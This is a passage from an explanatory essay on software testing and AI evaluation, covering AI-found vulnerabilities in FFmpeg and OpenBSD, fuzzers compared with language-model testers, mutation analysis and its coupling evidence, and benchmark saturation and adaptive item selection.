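In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search in stages for rare behaviour, in this case answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves. Their method keeps the prompts that produce the worst answers, searches for similar prompts that produce even worse ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, a program had assembled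 the prompts from fragments of text, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Both methods also require testers to know in advance what kind of failure they are looking for.

### Does a new kind of tester reset the curve?

Each further failure takes more effort to find when the search method stays the same. How often a failure turns up depends on how people look for it, so a bug that one tester hits once in a billion tries may be easy for another to find. The security researcher Cornelius Aschermann made this objection when Böhme and Falk discussed their results on Twitter, arguing that better fuzzers can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. Böhme and Falk agreed that when a fuzzer stops finding bugs, people should build a better one instead of just buying more machines.

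AI models have now provided a large test of this idea. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old vulnerability that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and records which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them. One slice then gets the number 65,535, so FFmpeg can't distinguish it from an empty position and writes outside the memory it should be using.

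People had fuzzed FFmpeg heavily for years. According to Anthropic, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reports, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. If those runs had been independent tests, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about one in 1.7 million. That rate could well hold for random video files, but it doesn't protect against someone who reads the code and builds a file to trigger the bug. Google (2024) had already warned that running a line of code does not show that it is bug-free, after AI-written fuzzing harnesses exposed a vulnerability that had probably existed for two decades.

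The FFmpeg bug was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, costing roughly $10,000, also found several other important vulnerabilities. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

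A bug's age alone is weak evidence that it was hard to find, because nobody may have looked hard for it. This caveat applies to the flaw described in Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026). An internal research model found the flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware.

Carlini and colleagues made a better comparison using programs that OSS-Fuzz already tests continuously. They gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points and graded the crashes on five levels of severity. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, caused only one crash above the second level, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Both models had the same number of runs, so the improvement came from Mythos Preview being better at searching.

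*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares BigSleep, which is based on a language model, with a specialised fuzzer called Fuzzilli. Google uses both to check new code in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. From April to September 2026, Fuzzilli filed 178 vulnerability reports and BigSleep filed 95. After Groß removed duplicates and reports that led to no fix, BigSleep was slightly ahead, with 45 vulnerabilities to Fuzzilli's 37.

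The fuzzer and the AI system often found different bugs. Comparing their bug reports showed only a 25% overlap in vulnerabilities, though this method tends to miss overlaps. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of about 60%. Even at 60%, a large share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one system, so replacing the fuzzer with the AI system would mean missing some of them. Groß recommends using both. He could not say which was cheaper per bug, because Google had not tuned either system for cost.

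So a new kind of tester does seem to start afresh, with many bugs that are easy for it to find. After that, each further bug probably takes more effort. Görz and colleagues saw an initial burst of bugs when projects began fuzzing, and AI testers may follow the same pattern. Carlini and colleagues already had to direct each copy of Mythos Preview to a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. We can't tell from Groß's comparison how soon the returns will diminish, because both systems were checking newly added code, which keeps supplying new bugs.

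AI testers may also recognise failures that fuzzers cannot. Most of the bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe involve misuse of memory, which an existing tool can confirm automatically. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers a harder kind, logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, and adding more fuzzing machines would not help find one that never causes a crash. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best.

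## How can testers measure what a test suite would miss?

Testers can estimate how much a test suite would miss by planting faults on purpose and checking how many the suite catches, because they know how many they planted. A better tester can also expose bugs that an old suite missed, but people usually want an estimate before anyone finds those bugs.

The most common method is mutation analysis. In *Mutation 2000*, Offutt and Untch trace it to a paper that Richard Lipton wrote for a university class in 1971. A tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, and plants one small fault in each. The testers run the suite on every mutant and calculate the *mutation score*, the share of mutants that the suite detects. They then study the undetected mutants, because each may represent a specific fault that the suite would miss.

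### A worked example

This function returns the smaller of two whole numbers:

```
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return a
    return b
```

Suppose the test suite for `smaller` checks that `smaller(2, 5)` returns 2 and that `smaller(4, 4)` returns 4. The function passes both tests, and together they run every line of it.

The tool creates mutants by applying *mutation operators*, which are rules such as "replace one comparison with another" or "replace one variable with another". Here are three of the mutants it might produce:

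| Change to the function | `smaller(2, 5)` | `smaller(4, 4)` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a < b` becomes `a > b` | 5 | 4 | Detected |
| `return b` becomes `return a` | 2 | 4 | Missed |
| `a < b` becomes `a <= b` | 2 | 4 | Equivalent to the original |

The mutant with `a > b` returns the larger number, so the first test catches it. The mutant with `return a` always returns the first number. The suite misses it because neither test puts the smaller number second. A third test, `smaller(5, 2)`, would catch it.

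No test can catch the mutant with `a <= b`, because it differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then returning `a` instead of `b` gives the same result. Testers call this an *equivalent mutant* and usually leave it out of the mutation score. The original suite therefore detects one of the two remaining mutants and scores 50%, and adding the third test raises the score to 100%.

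Many teams judge their tests by code coverage instead. The original suite has full coverage, but it couldn't distinguish the function from one that ignores its second input. Coverage also doesn't depend on the grader. If someone deleted the expected answers from the tests, coverage would stay at 100%, but the suite would no longer detect any of these mutants. A mutation score measures both the tests and the grader, because a mutant is detected only if a test triggers the planted fault and the grader flags the result as wrong.

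Some tools bypass the grader and compare each mutant's output with the original program's output. Offutt and Untch describe a process in which the tester first confirms that the original's output is correct. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, accidentally shows why this check matters. Its example is a small program for converting line endings, which one of the authors used regularly and believed to be correct. The authors expected a certain test to detect one of the mutants, but the mutant and the original gave the same output. Both outputs were wrong because the original had a fault that nobody had noticed.

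### Why people have to check the survivors

When a mutant survives, either the suite is missing a test or the mutant is equivalent to the original program, and no tool can always determine which.

Suppose a function runs another program, H, and then returns `a`, while the mutant runs H and then returns `b`. If H stops, the two versions can give different answers. If H runs forever, neither version returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent. A tool that could identify every equivalent mutant could therefore determine whether any given program will stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

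*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) shows that no tool for ordinary programming languages can always produce enough tests to catch every mutant that isn't equivalent to the original program. If such a tool existed, anyone could determine whether a mutant was equivalent by running those tests on it and on the original and comparing the results. But no method can determine equivalence in general.

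Tools can recognise many equivalent mutants, including easy ones like `a <= b`. People have to judge the rest, which Offutt and Untch describe as tedious and error-prone, and mistakes change the score. If a suite detects 81 of 100 mutants and ten of the others are equivalent, its true score is 90%, but a tester who doesn't recognise those ten will report 81%.

Mutation analysis also takes a lot of computation, because the number of mutants can grow with the square of the program's size and each one may need many test runs. Google's solution, described in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), is to show developers a few surviving mutants during code review instead of computing a score. The system mutates only lines that the developer has just changed and that some test already runs. It creates at most one mutant per line, shows at most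 seven per file, and skips code such as logging statements, where a test for the mutant would be pointless. One mutant per line seems to be enough. When Petrović and colleagues generated every mutant they could, the test suite detected either all of the mutants on a line or none of them in more than 90% of cases.

By 2021 the system had created 14.7 million mutants across 662,584 code changes. Developers who saw mutants typically changed one block of test code during review, while those who saw only coverage results typically changed none. The more often the system had shown mutants in a file, the fewer new mutants survived there. This is good evidence that developers wrote tests that could catch more than the particular mutants they had seen. But all the mutants came from the same five operators, so this evidence doesn't show that the tests caught more real bugs.

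### What the method assumes

A suite that detects 80% of mutants may not detect 80% of real faults. Suppose it has found 20 real faults. If it detects real faults at the same rate as mutants, the program started with about 25 and about five remain. If it detects them at half that rate, the program started with about 50 and about 30 remain. *Fault-Based Testing* describes this kind of estimate and warns against trusting it much, though it says a prediction with known weaknesses is better than a guess.

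The case for mutants depends on two assumptions from *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The first is that programmers are competent, so an incorrect program is at least close to a correct one. Testers can then look for small departures from the program instead of every possible mistake. The second, called the *coupling effect*, is that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones.

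One reason to expect coupling is that a complex fault amounts to several small changes, and a test that detects one of them will probably detect the combination, unless the changes hide each other's effects. For example, if someone flips the comparison in `smaller` and also swaps the two return statements, the function is still correct, although a test could have caught the flipped comparison alone.

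Budd and colleagues proved that coupling holds for a very restricted kind of program, a decision table, if the table meets certain requirements. A decision table is a grid of rules such as "if the customer is new and the order is large, ask for a deposit". Each of their mutants changes one "don't care" entry to a yes or a no. When the requirements are met, tests that detect all of these mutants also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. The proof fails without the requirement that no two rules lead to the same actions. Budd and colleagues give a table with four yes-or-no conditions and eight tests that detect all of its mutants, but a different table passes the same tests and handles another input differently. Ordinary programs are far less tidy than decision tables, so experiments are needed to find out whether coupling holds for them.

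### How many real bugs are coupled to mutants?

Early experiments were small. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. If hand-planted faults are harder to detect, a tester who uses them will tend to underrate the suite. But only one program in that experiment contained real faults, and it had fewer than 6,000 lines of code. Other researchers repeated the work on that program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults.

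Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) ran a much larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs with a total of 321,000 lines of code. For each bug, they compared how many mutants the program's test suite detected with and without a test that reveals the bug. They counted the bug as coupled if adding the test made the suite detect at least one more mutant. Of the 357 bugs, 262 (73%) were coupled.

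The link was often slight. Added tests that ran code no earlier test had reached detected 28 more mutants on average. The others revealed a bug in code the suite already ran, where testers most need a better measure than coverage. These tests detected only two more mutants on average, and about 40% of them detected no additional ones.

Petrović and colleagues did a similar analysis at Google, using 1,502 high-priority bugs in C++, Java, Python and Go. They looked for mutants that survived the tests before the bug was fixed and that only the tests revealing the bug could detect. They found at least one such mutant for 1,043 of the bugs, or about 70%. This is reassuringly close to the result for the five open-source programs, which have little in common with Google's code.

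Petrović and colleagues conclude that developers could have prevented these bugs if they had seen the mutants in time, but this goes further than the evidence. Both studies show that a test which reveals the bug also detects the mutant. But to prevent the bug, a developer would have to start from the mutant and write a test that also reveals the bug.

For example, suppose a version of `smaller` wrongly ignores its second number when that number is negative. The test `smaller(5, -2)` detects both this fault and the mutant that always returns the first number, so the fault is coupled to that mutant by these studies' definition. But a developer who sees the mutant could easily write `smaller(5, 2)` instead, which detects the mutant and misses the fault. Developers at Google may well write more thorough tests, as the falling number of surviving mutants suggests. Still, 70% is better read as an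 upper estimate of the share of these bugs that the mutants could have prevented.

It also applies only to bugs that somebody found. Just and colleagues included only bugs that an automated test could reproduce. Bugs that are hard to find or reproduce may be less closely coupled to mutants, and those are the bugs testers would most like to know about.

Gay and Salahirad (2023) report a figure that looks much worse in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* They studied 144 bugs from a collection that grew out of the one by Just and colleagues, and created 32,002 mutants by altering the lines developers had changed to fix those bugs. Only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to the real bug.

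This result is compatible with the earlier ones because Just and colleagues asked whether a bug had at least one coupled mutant, while Gay and Salahirad asked how many of the mutants were coupled. Gay and Salahirad also used a much stricter definition, counting a mutant as strongly coupled only if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real bug did, and for the same reasons. A further 9.03% of mutants made those tests fail for the same reasons but made other tests fail too. About a fifth of the mutants didn't compile, and one operator produced well over half of the mutants, so the overall percentage depends a lot on the choice of tool.

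Their result is closer to the others when counted by bug, since 74 of the 144 bugs (51%) had at least one strongly coupled mutant. A single mutant picked at random will probably be a poor imitation of the real bug, but a tester who generates hundreds has about an even chance of including a very good one.

### Does a higher score mean a better suite?

A test suite could get a high mutation score by catching many mutants that don't resemble real bugs. To investigate this, Just and colleagues used three tools to generate 35,141 test suites. Suites that detected a real bug usually had higher mutation scores than suites that missed it, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. In four of the five programs, mutation score was a significantly better guide to bug detection than coverage.

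But the suites also differed in size, averaging 68 tests with one tool and 6,929 with another. A larger suite has more chances to detect both mutants and bugs, so mutation score and bug detection can rise together even if the score adds no information beyond suite size. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) studied real faults in C and Java programs and found that the correlation between mutation score and fault detection was weak when they controlled for suite size.

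They also found that the suites with the highest scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. These results are compatible. A small difference in score is weak evidence that one suite is better than another, but a team that keeps adding tests to catch surviving mutants will probably end up with a better suite. This supports Google's decision to show developers the mutants and ignore the score.

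Mutation analysis could only partly explain why the old tests at Ericsson failed less and less often over the years. Planting similar faults every year would show whether the suite was still catching the same share of them. A sharp fall in that share would almost certainly mean the suite had become weaker. But even if the share held steady, the suite could still be missing more of the real bugs, because developers might now be making mistakes that the planted faults don't resemble.

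### Bugs that no mutant resembles

Just and colleagues inspected all 95 of their uncoupled bugs and found that better mutation operators could have produced a coupled mutant for 32 of them. In one, the programmer searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. Both searches are standard functions, so a tool could easily swap them. In another, the programmer forgot a step that makes text safe to put on a web page, and a tool could plant the same kind of fault by deleting such a step elsewhere.

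They found no suitable operator for the other 63 bugs, more than a sixth of the collection. In 37 of these cases, the algorithm was wrong, and developers changed or rewrote it to fix the bug. Others involved code that should not have been there, or quirks of computer arithmetic. One program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. This works in ordinary mathematics, but in 32-bit whole-number arithmetic, 65,536 times 65,536 is too large to store and comes out as zero.

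Petrović and colleagues inspected a random 50 of their 459 uncoupled bugs and found a similar pattern. Stronger versions of existing operators would have helped with 14, and new operators with 13. The remaining 23 had no obvious operator. Some of these involved subtle changes to a program's settings, and others were mistakes in the specification or in the rules systems use to communicate. If the sample is representative, mutation analysis would have missed about 14% of all the bugs they studied even with these improvements.

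Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutants can help test whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm. Suppose the people who asked for `smaller` wanted the number closer to zero. Given −7 and 2, the function returns −7, but they wanted 2. A programmer who misunderstood the request will probably write tests that also expect −7. Those tests can detect every non-equivalent mutant of the function and score 100%, even though the function does the wrong job.

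In this example, more mutants wouldn't help. Each mutant changes the existing program, so that program is the method's standard of correctness. Someone has to compare the program with what its users need.

### Can language models write more realistic mutants?

More varied mutants would help with bugs for which an operator is weak or missing, but their number grows quickly. Petrović and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing each function call with every compatible alternative more than quadrupled the number of mutants. Most of those replacements would be absurd, and developers would soon stop looking at them. Researchers at Facebook tried learning operators from past changes that had caused bugs. The resulting mutants survived existing tests more often, but the operators applied to less of the code.

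Language models can get around this because they can read the surrounding code and choose a mistake that a programmer might make there. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared mutants generated by language models with rule-based ones on 851 real bugs in Java programs. The language models' mutants were more varied and behaved more like the real bugs. They scored about 88% on the study's measure of fault detection, against 42% for the rule-based mutants. But more of them failed to compile, duplicated other mutants or were equivalent to the original program.

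A model may have seen well-known bugs during training and could be reproducing them from memory. Wang and colleagues included a newer set of bugs to reduce this risk. The gap of 46 percentage points is also large, so memory is unlikely to explain all of it.

Testers need planted faults that make a program go wrong in a similar way to real bugs, so that similar tests will catch both. Whether the faults look like real bugs in the code matters much less. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* compared several methods of planting faults, including some based on machine learning, and found that a fault that looks like a real bug doesn't necessarily behave like one. Changing a single symbol can sometimes reproduce a bug's behavior better than planting a fault that closely resembles it.

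*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to write mutants with faults that could expose users' private data, and then writes tests to catch them. From 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta's Android apps, it produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. Engineers who reviewed the tests accepted 73% of them but judged only 36% to be relevant to privacy. They evidently found many of the tests useful for other reasons, but the result also suggests that it is hard to aim mutants at a chosen kind of bug.

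The same tool uses a language model to judge which mutants are equivalent. With simple filtering beforehand, 95% of the mutants it labelled equivalent were, and it found 96% of the equivalent ones. Turing's result rules out a perfect method for all programs, but a method can still be right nearly all the time on the programs people write.

Model-written mutants could also imitate some of the algorithmic mistakes that rule-based mutants can't. A model could rewrite a whole function based on a plausible misunderstanding, such as confusing the smaller number with the one closer to zero. Running the tests on the rewritten function would show whether they can distinguish the two interpretations, but not which one the users wanted.

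### Does coupling weaken as programmers improve?

Mutation analysis assumes that programmers are competent and make small mistakes. More competent programmers make fewer small mistakes, and their remaining bugs may be mostly misunderstandings and bad choices of algorithm, which mutants imitate poorly.

Suppose a programmer's work contains 100 bugs and 70 are coupled to mutants, the same share as at Google. A better programmer avoids 90% of the coupled bugs but only a third of the others, which leaves seven coupled bugs and 20 uncoupled ones. The software now has 27 bugs instead of 100, but a test suite that catches every mutant protects against only 26% of them, down from 70%.

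This is an inference from the kinds of bug that turned out to be uncoupled, and the numbers are invented. Improvement could instead make coupling stronger, because experienced programmers may be especially good at choosing algorithms and understanding what users want, yet still type the wrong variable when tired. The similar results from Google and open-source projects give no sign of a decline in coupling, but neither study compared programmers by skill.

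Mutation testing itself might produce the same effect. If developers write tests for every mutant they see, those tests should catch more coupled bugs before release, so a growing share of the bugs that escape will be uncoupled. This would be a case of Beizer's pesticide paradox. Google could check for it by comparing bugs from projects that do and don't use mutation testing. The system was switched on for 10.8% of the bug fixes that Petrović and colleagues analysed, or roughly 160 bugs, which should be enough to reveal a large difference.

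This question matters more now that AI models write so much software. If the bugs that remain in their code come mostly from misreading requests, mutants made by changing a symbol will be poor predictors of what the tests miss. The same concern applies when researchers plant faults to test an AI evaluation, since a stronger model's mistakes may not resemble the planted ones.

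## What does a benchmark stop telling us when scores near the top?

People usually notice that an AI benchmark is becoming less useful when the best scores approach 100%. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam to delay this problem. Leading models had passed 90% on older tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam makers' paper, says that such high scores limit what anyone can learn about the best models. The exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed them, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

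*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best model at first scored 8% on the exam. By April 1, 2025, the top score on the questions without images was 18.57%, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because Fable could use tools, but tools probably don't explain most of the rise.

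The exam already has a successor, HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the company tests models, includes HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original exam as a "legacy" evaluation. The original became a legacy test in under two years, while the best models were still failing about a quarter of it.

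### Which items separate two models?

An item that every model passes adds one point to every score, and an item that every model fails adds none, so deleting either would leave the ranking unchanged. If the five best models all pass the same 440 items on a 500-item benchmark and all fail the same 20, only the other 40 items determine their order.

Psychologists have a way to put numbers on this, called item response theory, which they developed for tests taken by people. In a common version, the probability $P$ that a model passes an item is:

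$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes it half the time. The item's discrimination, $a$, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. If $a$ is 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time, and a model 4.6 units above passes it 99% of the time. Researchers use a program to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit a table of which models passed which items.

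The formula also gives the *information* in an item, which measures how much one result helps to pin down a model's ability:

$$I=a^2P(1-P)$$

With $a=1$, an item that a model passes half the time carries 0.25 units of information, and one that it passes 99% of the time carries 0.0099, about 25 times less. If a pass was almost certain in advance, seeing one tells us very little. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate (roughly how far off it is likely to be) is about one divided by the square root of the total. This gives the number of items needed for a standard error of 0.2:

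| Chance that the model passes each item | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.19 | about 130 |
| 90% | 0.09 | about 280 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | about 25,000 |

The information formula is symmetrical, so a test that is too hard is as uninformative as one that is too easy. Humanity's Last Exam was too hard at first. On the April 2025 leaderboard, Scale AI ranked seven models joint fourth, with scores from 6.58% to 8.61%. If all the questions were equally hard, each would provide about 0.07 units of information for a model scoring 8% and 0.19 for one scoring 74%. By that rough measure, the exam measures the ability of today's best model better than it measured that of the best model at its launch. A very hard test can become more useful as models improve, which is a good reason to start with one.

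### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when scores are close to its ceiling and it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models. They drew benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and from widely cited papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with a clear scoring method and reasonably current leaderboards, then filled some gaps, for example in multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the resulting 60 benchmarks.

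Their saturation index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$, on a benchmark of $n$ items:

$$S=\exp(-R^2),\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}}$$

The denominator estimates how much the gap between two scores would vary by chance. If the top five models have identical scores, $R$ is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when the index is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below that. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

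These results depend heavily on $\alpha$. The usual formula for random error has $\alpha=1$, so every item counts. Akhtar and colleagues set it to 0.5, which replaces the number of items with its square root, so 500 items count as about 22. They did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise get a very low index almost automatically. This practical choice doesn't mean that a 500-item test has only the precision of a 22-item one.

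Consider a benchmark with 500 items, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 93%. With the discount, the expected noise is 7.1 percentage points. The two-point gap is small relative to that noise ($R=0.28$), so the index is 0.92, which indicates very high saturation. Without the discount, the noise is 1.5 points, $R$ is 1.33 and the index is 0.17, which indicates low saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues describe five benchmarks in detail, and it is easy to recalculate their indices without the discount:

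| Benchmark | Items | Gap between best and fifth-best | Published index | Index without discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

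Removing the discount leaves only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks at the same level of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues reply that the order of the benchmarks hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92, and that most moves are to a neighbouring level. The order is stable, but three of the five benchmarks above move by at least two levels. Every move is downwards, because counting more items can only lower the index. The index is therefore a fair guide to which benchmarks are the most crowded at the top, but its count of 29 out of 60 is a poor estimate of how many have stopped working.

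Removing the discount doesn't settle whether a model scoring 95% is really better than one scoring 93%. At the usual 95% confidence level, which Akhtar and colleagues also use, $R$ has to be above 1.96, and here it is only 1.33. But this test uses only the totals, even though all the models answered the same questions. The higher-scoring model fails 25 items and the other fails 35. If the lower-scoring model fails the same 25 and ten more, the models differ on only ten items, all in favour of the higher-scoring one. A split that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 500 times. If the models have no failures in common, they differ on 60 items, split 35 to 25, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. Developers could therefore learn much more from a crowded leaderboard if it showed each model's result on every item.

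The index also can't distinguish a saturated benchmark from one on which progress has stalled. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if scores are near its ceiling, and "stagnated" if the top models are close together further down. But the true ceiling is usually unknown, so they use the best score so far instead, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, yet its top score was about 79%. Stagnation can end, and a slide deck by Akhtar and Reuel (2026), also called *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, gives the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which models clustered until a breakthrough separated them.

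A low index doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will stay in use for long, either. Humanity's Last Exam had the lowest index of the five, and Akhtar and colleagues judged that it could still distinguish models well. But Artificial Analysis now lists it as a legacy evaluation, along with MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench.

### Do older or public benchmarks saturate more?

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's age and size are the best predictors of saturation, and that keeping the test questions private doesn't help prevent it. The evidence for all three claims is weaker than they suggest in their summary.

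Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest. The paper notes that this trend is not statistically significant. In a group of about 20 benchmarks, a difference of 12 percentage points is only two or three benchmarks. The more striking result is that over 40% of benchmarks less than two years old were already highly saturated.

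The study might also understate the effect of age. It only included benchmarks that were in current use and had recent results, so it probably excludes many old tests that people abandoned once every model passed them. The old benchmarks that remain may be unusually durable.

The finding about size is partly a consequence of the formula. The same scores of 95% and 93% give an index of 0.92 on 500 items but 0.70 on 10,000. Larger benchmarks will therefore tend to look less saturated whether or not their items are any better. Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression with nine kinds of predictor, including age and size, which accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. But size is also used to calculate the index, and with only 60 benchmarks, some of the fit may be accidental.

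The advice to make benchmarks larger is still sound, since more items reduce noise, but it isn't very efficient if the new items resemble the old ones. If a model passes 99% of such items, adding a thousand more provides about as much information as adding 40 items that it passes half the time.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support the claim in Akhtar and Reuel's slides that the value of private test sets is a busted myth. Private tests are meant to keep models from learning the answers in training. If secrecy halved the chance of high saturation, from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were highly saturated, and private tests would then look no better than public ones.

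The study has more evidence on answer format. It found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with fixed answer choices and 31 that ask for free-form answers, and the two groups were of similar age. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49. Citations had little relation to saturation once the researchers allowed for age. The most promising result for benchmark builders is that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, though Akhtar and colleagues warn that age may still distort this comparison.

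### When a high score means mastery

Saturation isn't necessarily bad news. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined ability and the top models all score near its ceiling, they may have mastered that ability, leaving no important difference to measure.

High scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fit this description fairly well. The best model solved 496 of the 500 problems and the fifth-best solved 491. We know that these models can solve such problems, but we know much less about which of them fails less often. The fifth-best made more than twice as many errors as the best, but a few faulty answer keys could account for much of that difference. Akhtar's team found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, ranging from wrong answers to questions that had leaked into training data. OpenAI retired the coding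 benchmark SWE-bench Verified over similar problems.

A score near the top of a benchmark also shows mastery only at that benchmark's level of difficulty. When models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 8%. Those models may well have mastered the kind of question in MMLU, but they were nowhere near mastering academic knowledge, as people often take a high MMLU score to mean. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most dangerous when a benchmark has known flaws, because people come to believe that a question about a model's abilities is settled. They worry especially about regulations that name fixed lists of benchmarks, since regulators may not be able to update the lists as fast as the benchmarks become saturated.

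### Choosing different items for each model

When most items are too easy for a strong model, computerised adaptive testing can avoid asking them. It begins with an item of middling difficulty and estimates the test-taker's ability from the answer. It then picks the item that would be most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. The next question is harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes this as concentrating on items near the model's ability and skipping those with an almost certain result.

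In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models. They used the results of 102 models on six existing benchmarks to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item. They then tested their method, Fluid Benchmarking, on six other models, using 61 to 94 copies of each saved at successive stages of training. Later copies should usually be better than earlier ones, so a good test should show steady progress.

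One measure was how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten randomly chosen items scored in the ordinary way, the prediction was off by 20 places on average. With ten adaptively chosen items, it was off by about ten. The advantage almost disappeared in longer tests. With 500 items, the error was 9.1 places for random items and 8.3 for adaptively chosen ones. Scoring the random items with item response theory reduced their error to 8.4, so almost all of the small improvement came from the scoring rather than the choice of items.

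Choosing items adaptively did make the scores steadier. With 500 items, scores from Fluid Benchmarking varied about half as much between successive copies of a model as scores from random items. Item response scoring without adaptive choice produced slightly less steady scores than ordinary scoring.

The method could also detect progress that ordinary scores missed. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's accuracy on 500 random items stopped rising consistently in the last 30% of its training. When Hofmann and colleagues chose 500 items adaptively instead, the model's estimated ability kept rising to the end, so HellaSwag could still measure its progress. By that stage, most of the random items were probably easy for the model, so noise in the score hid its gains on the hard ones.

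As a useful side effect, adaptive tests rarely pick items with wrong answer keys. Strong models don't pass these items more often than weak ones, so their estimated discrimination, $a$, is low. Information depends on the square of $a$, so these items provide little of it. On MMLU, a random selection of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive selection contained 0.01.

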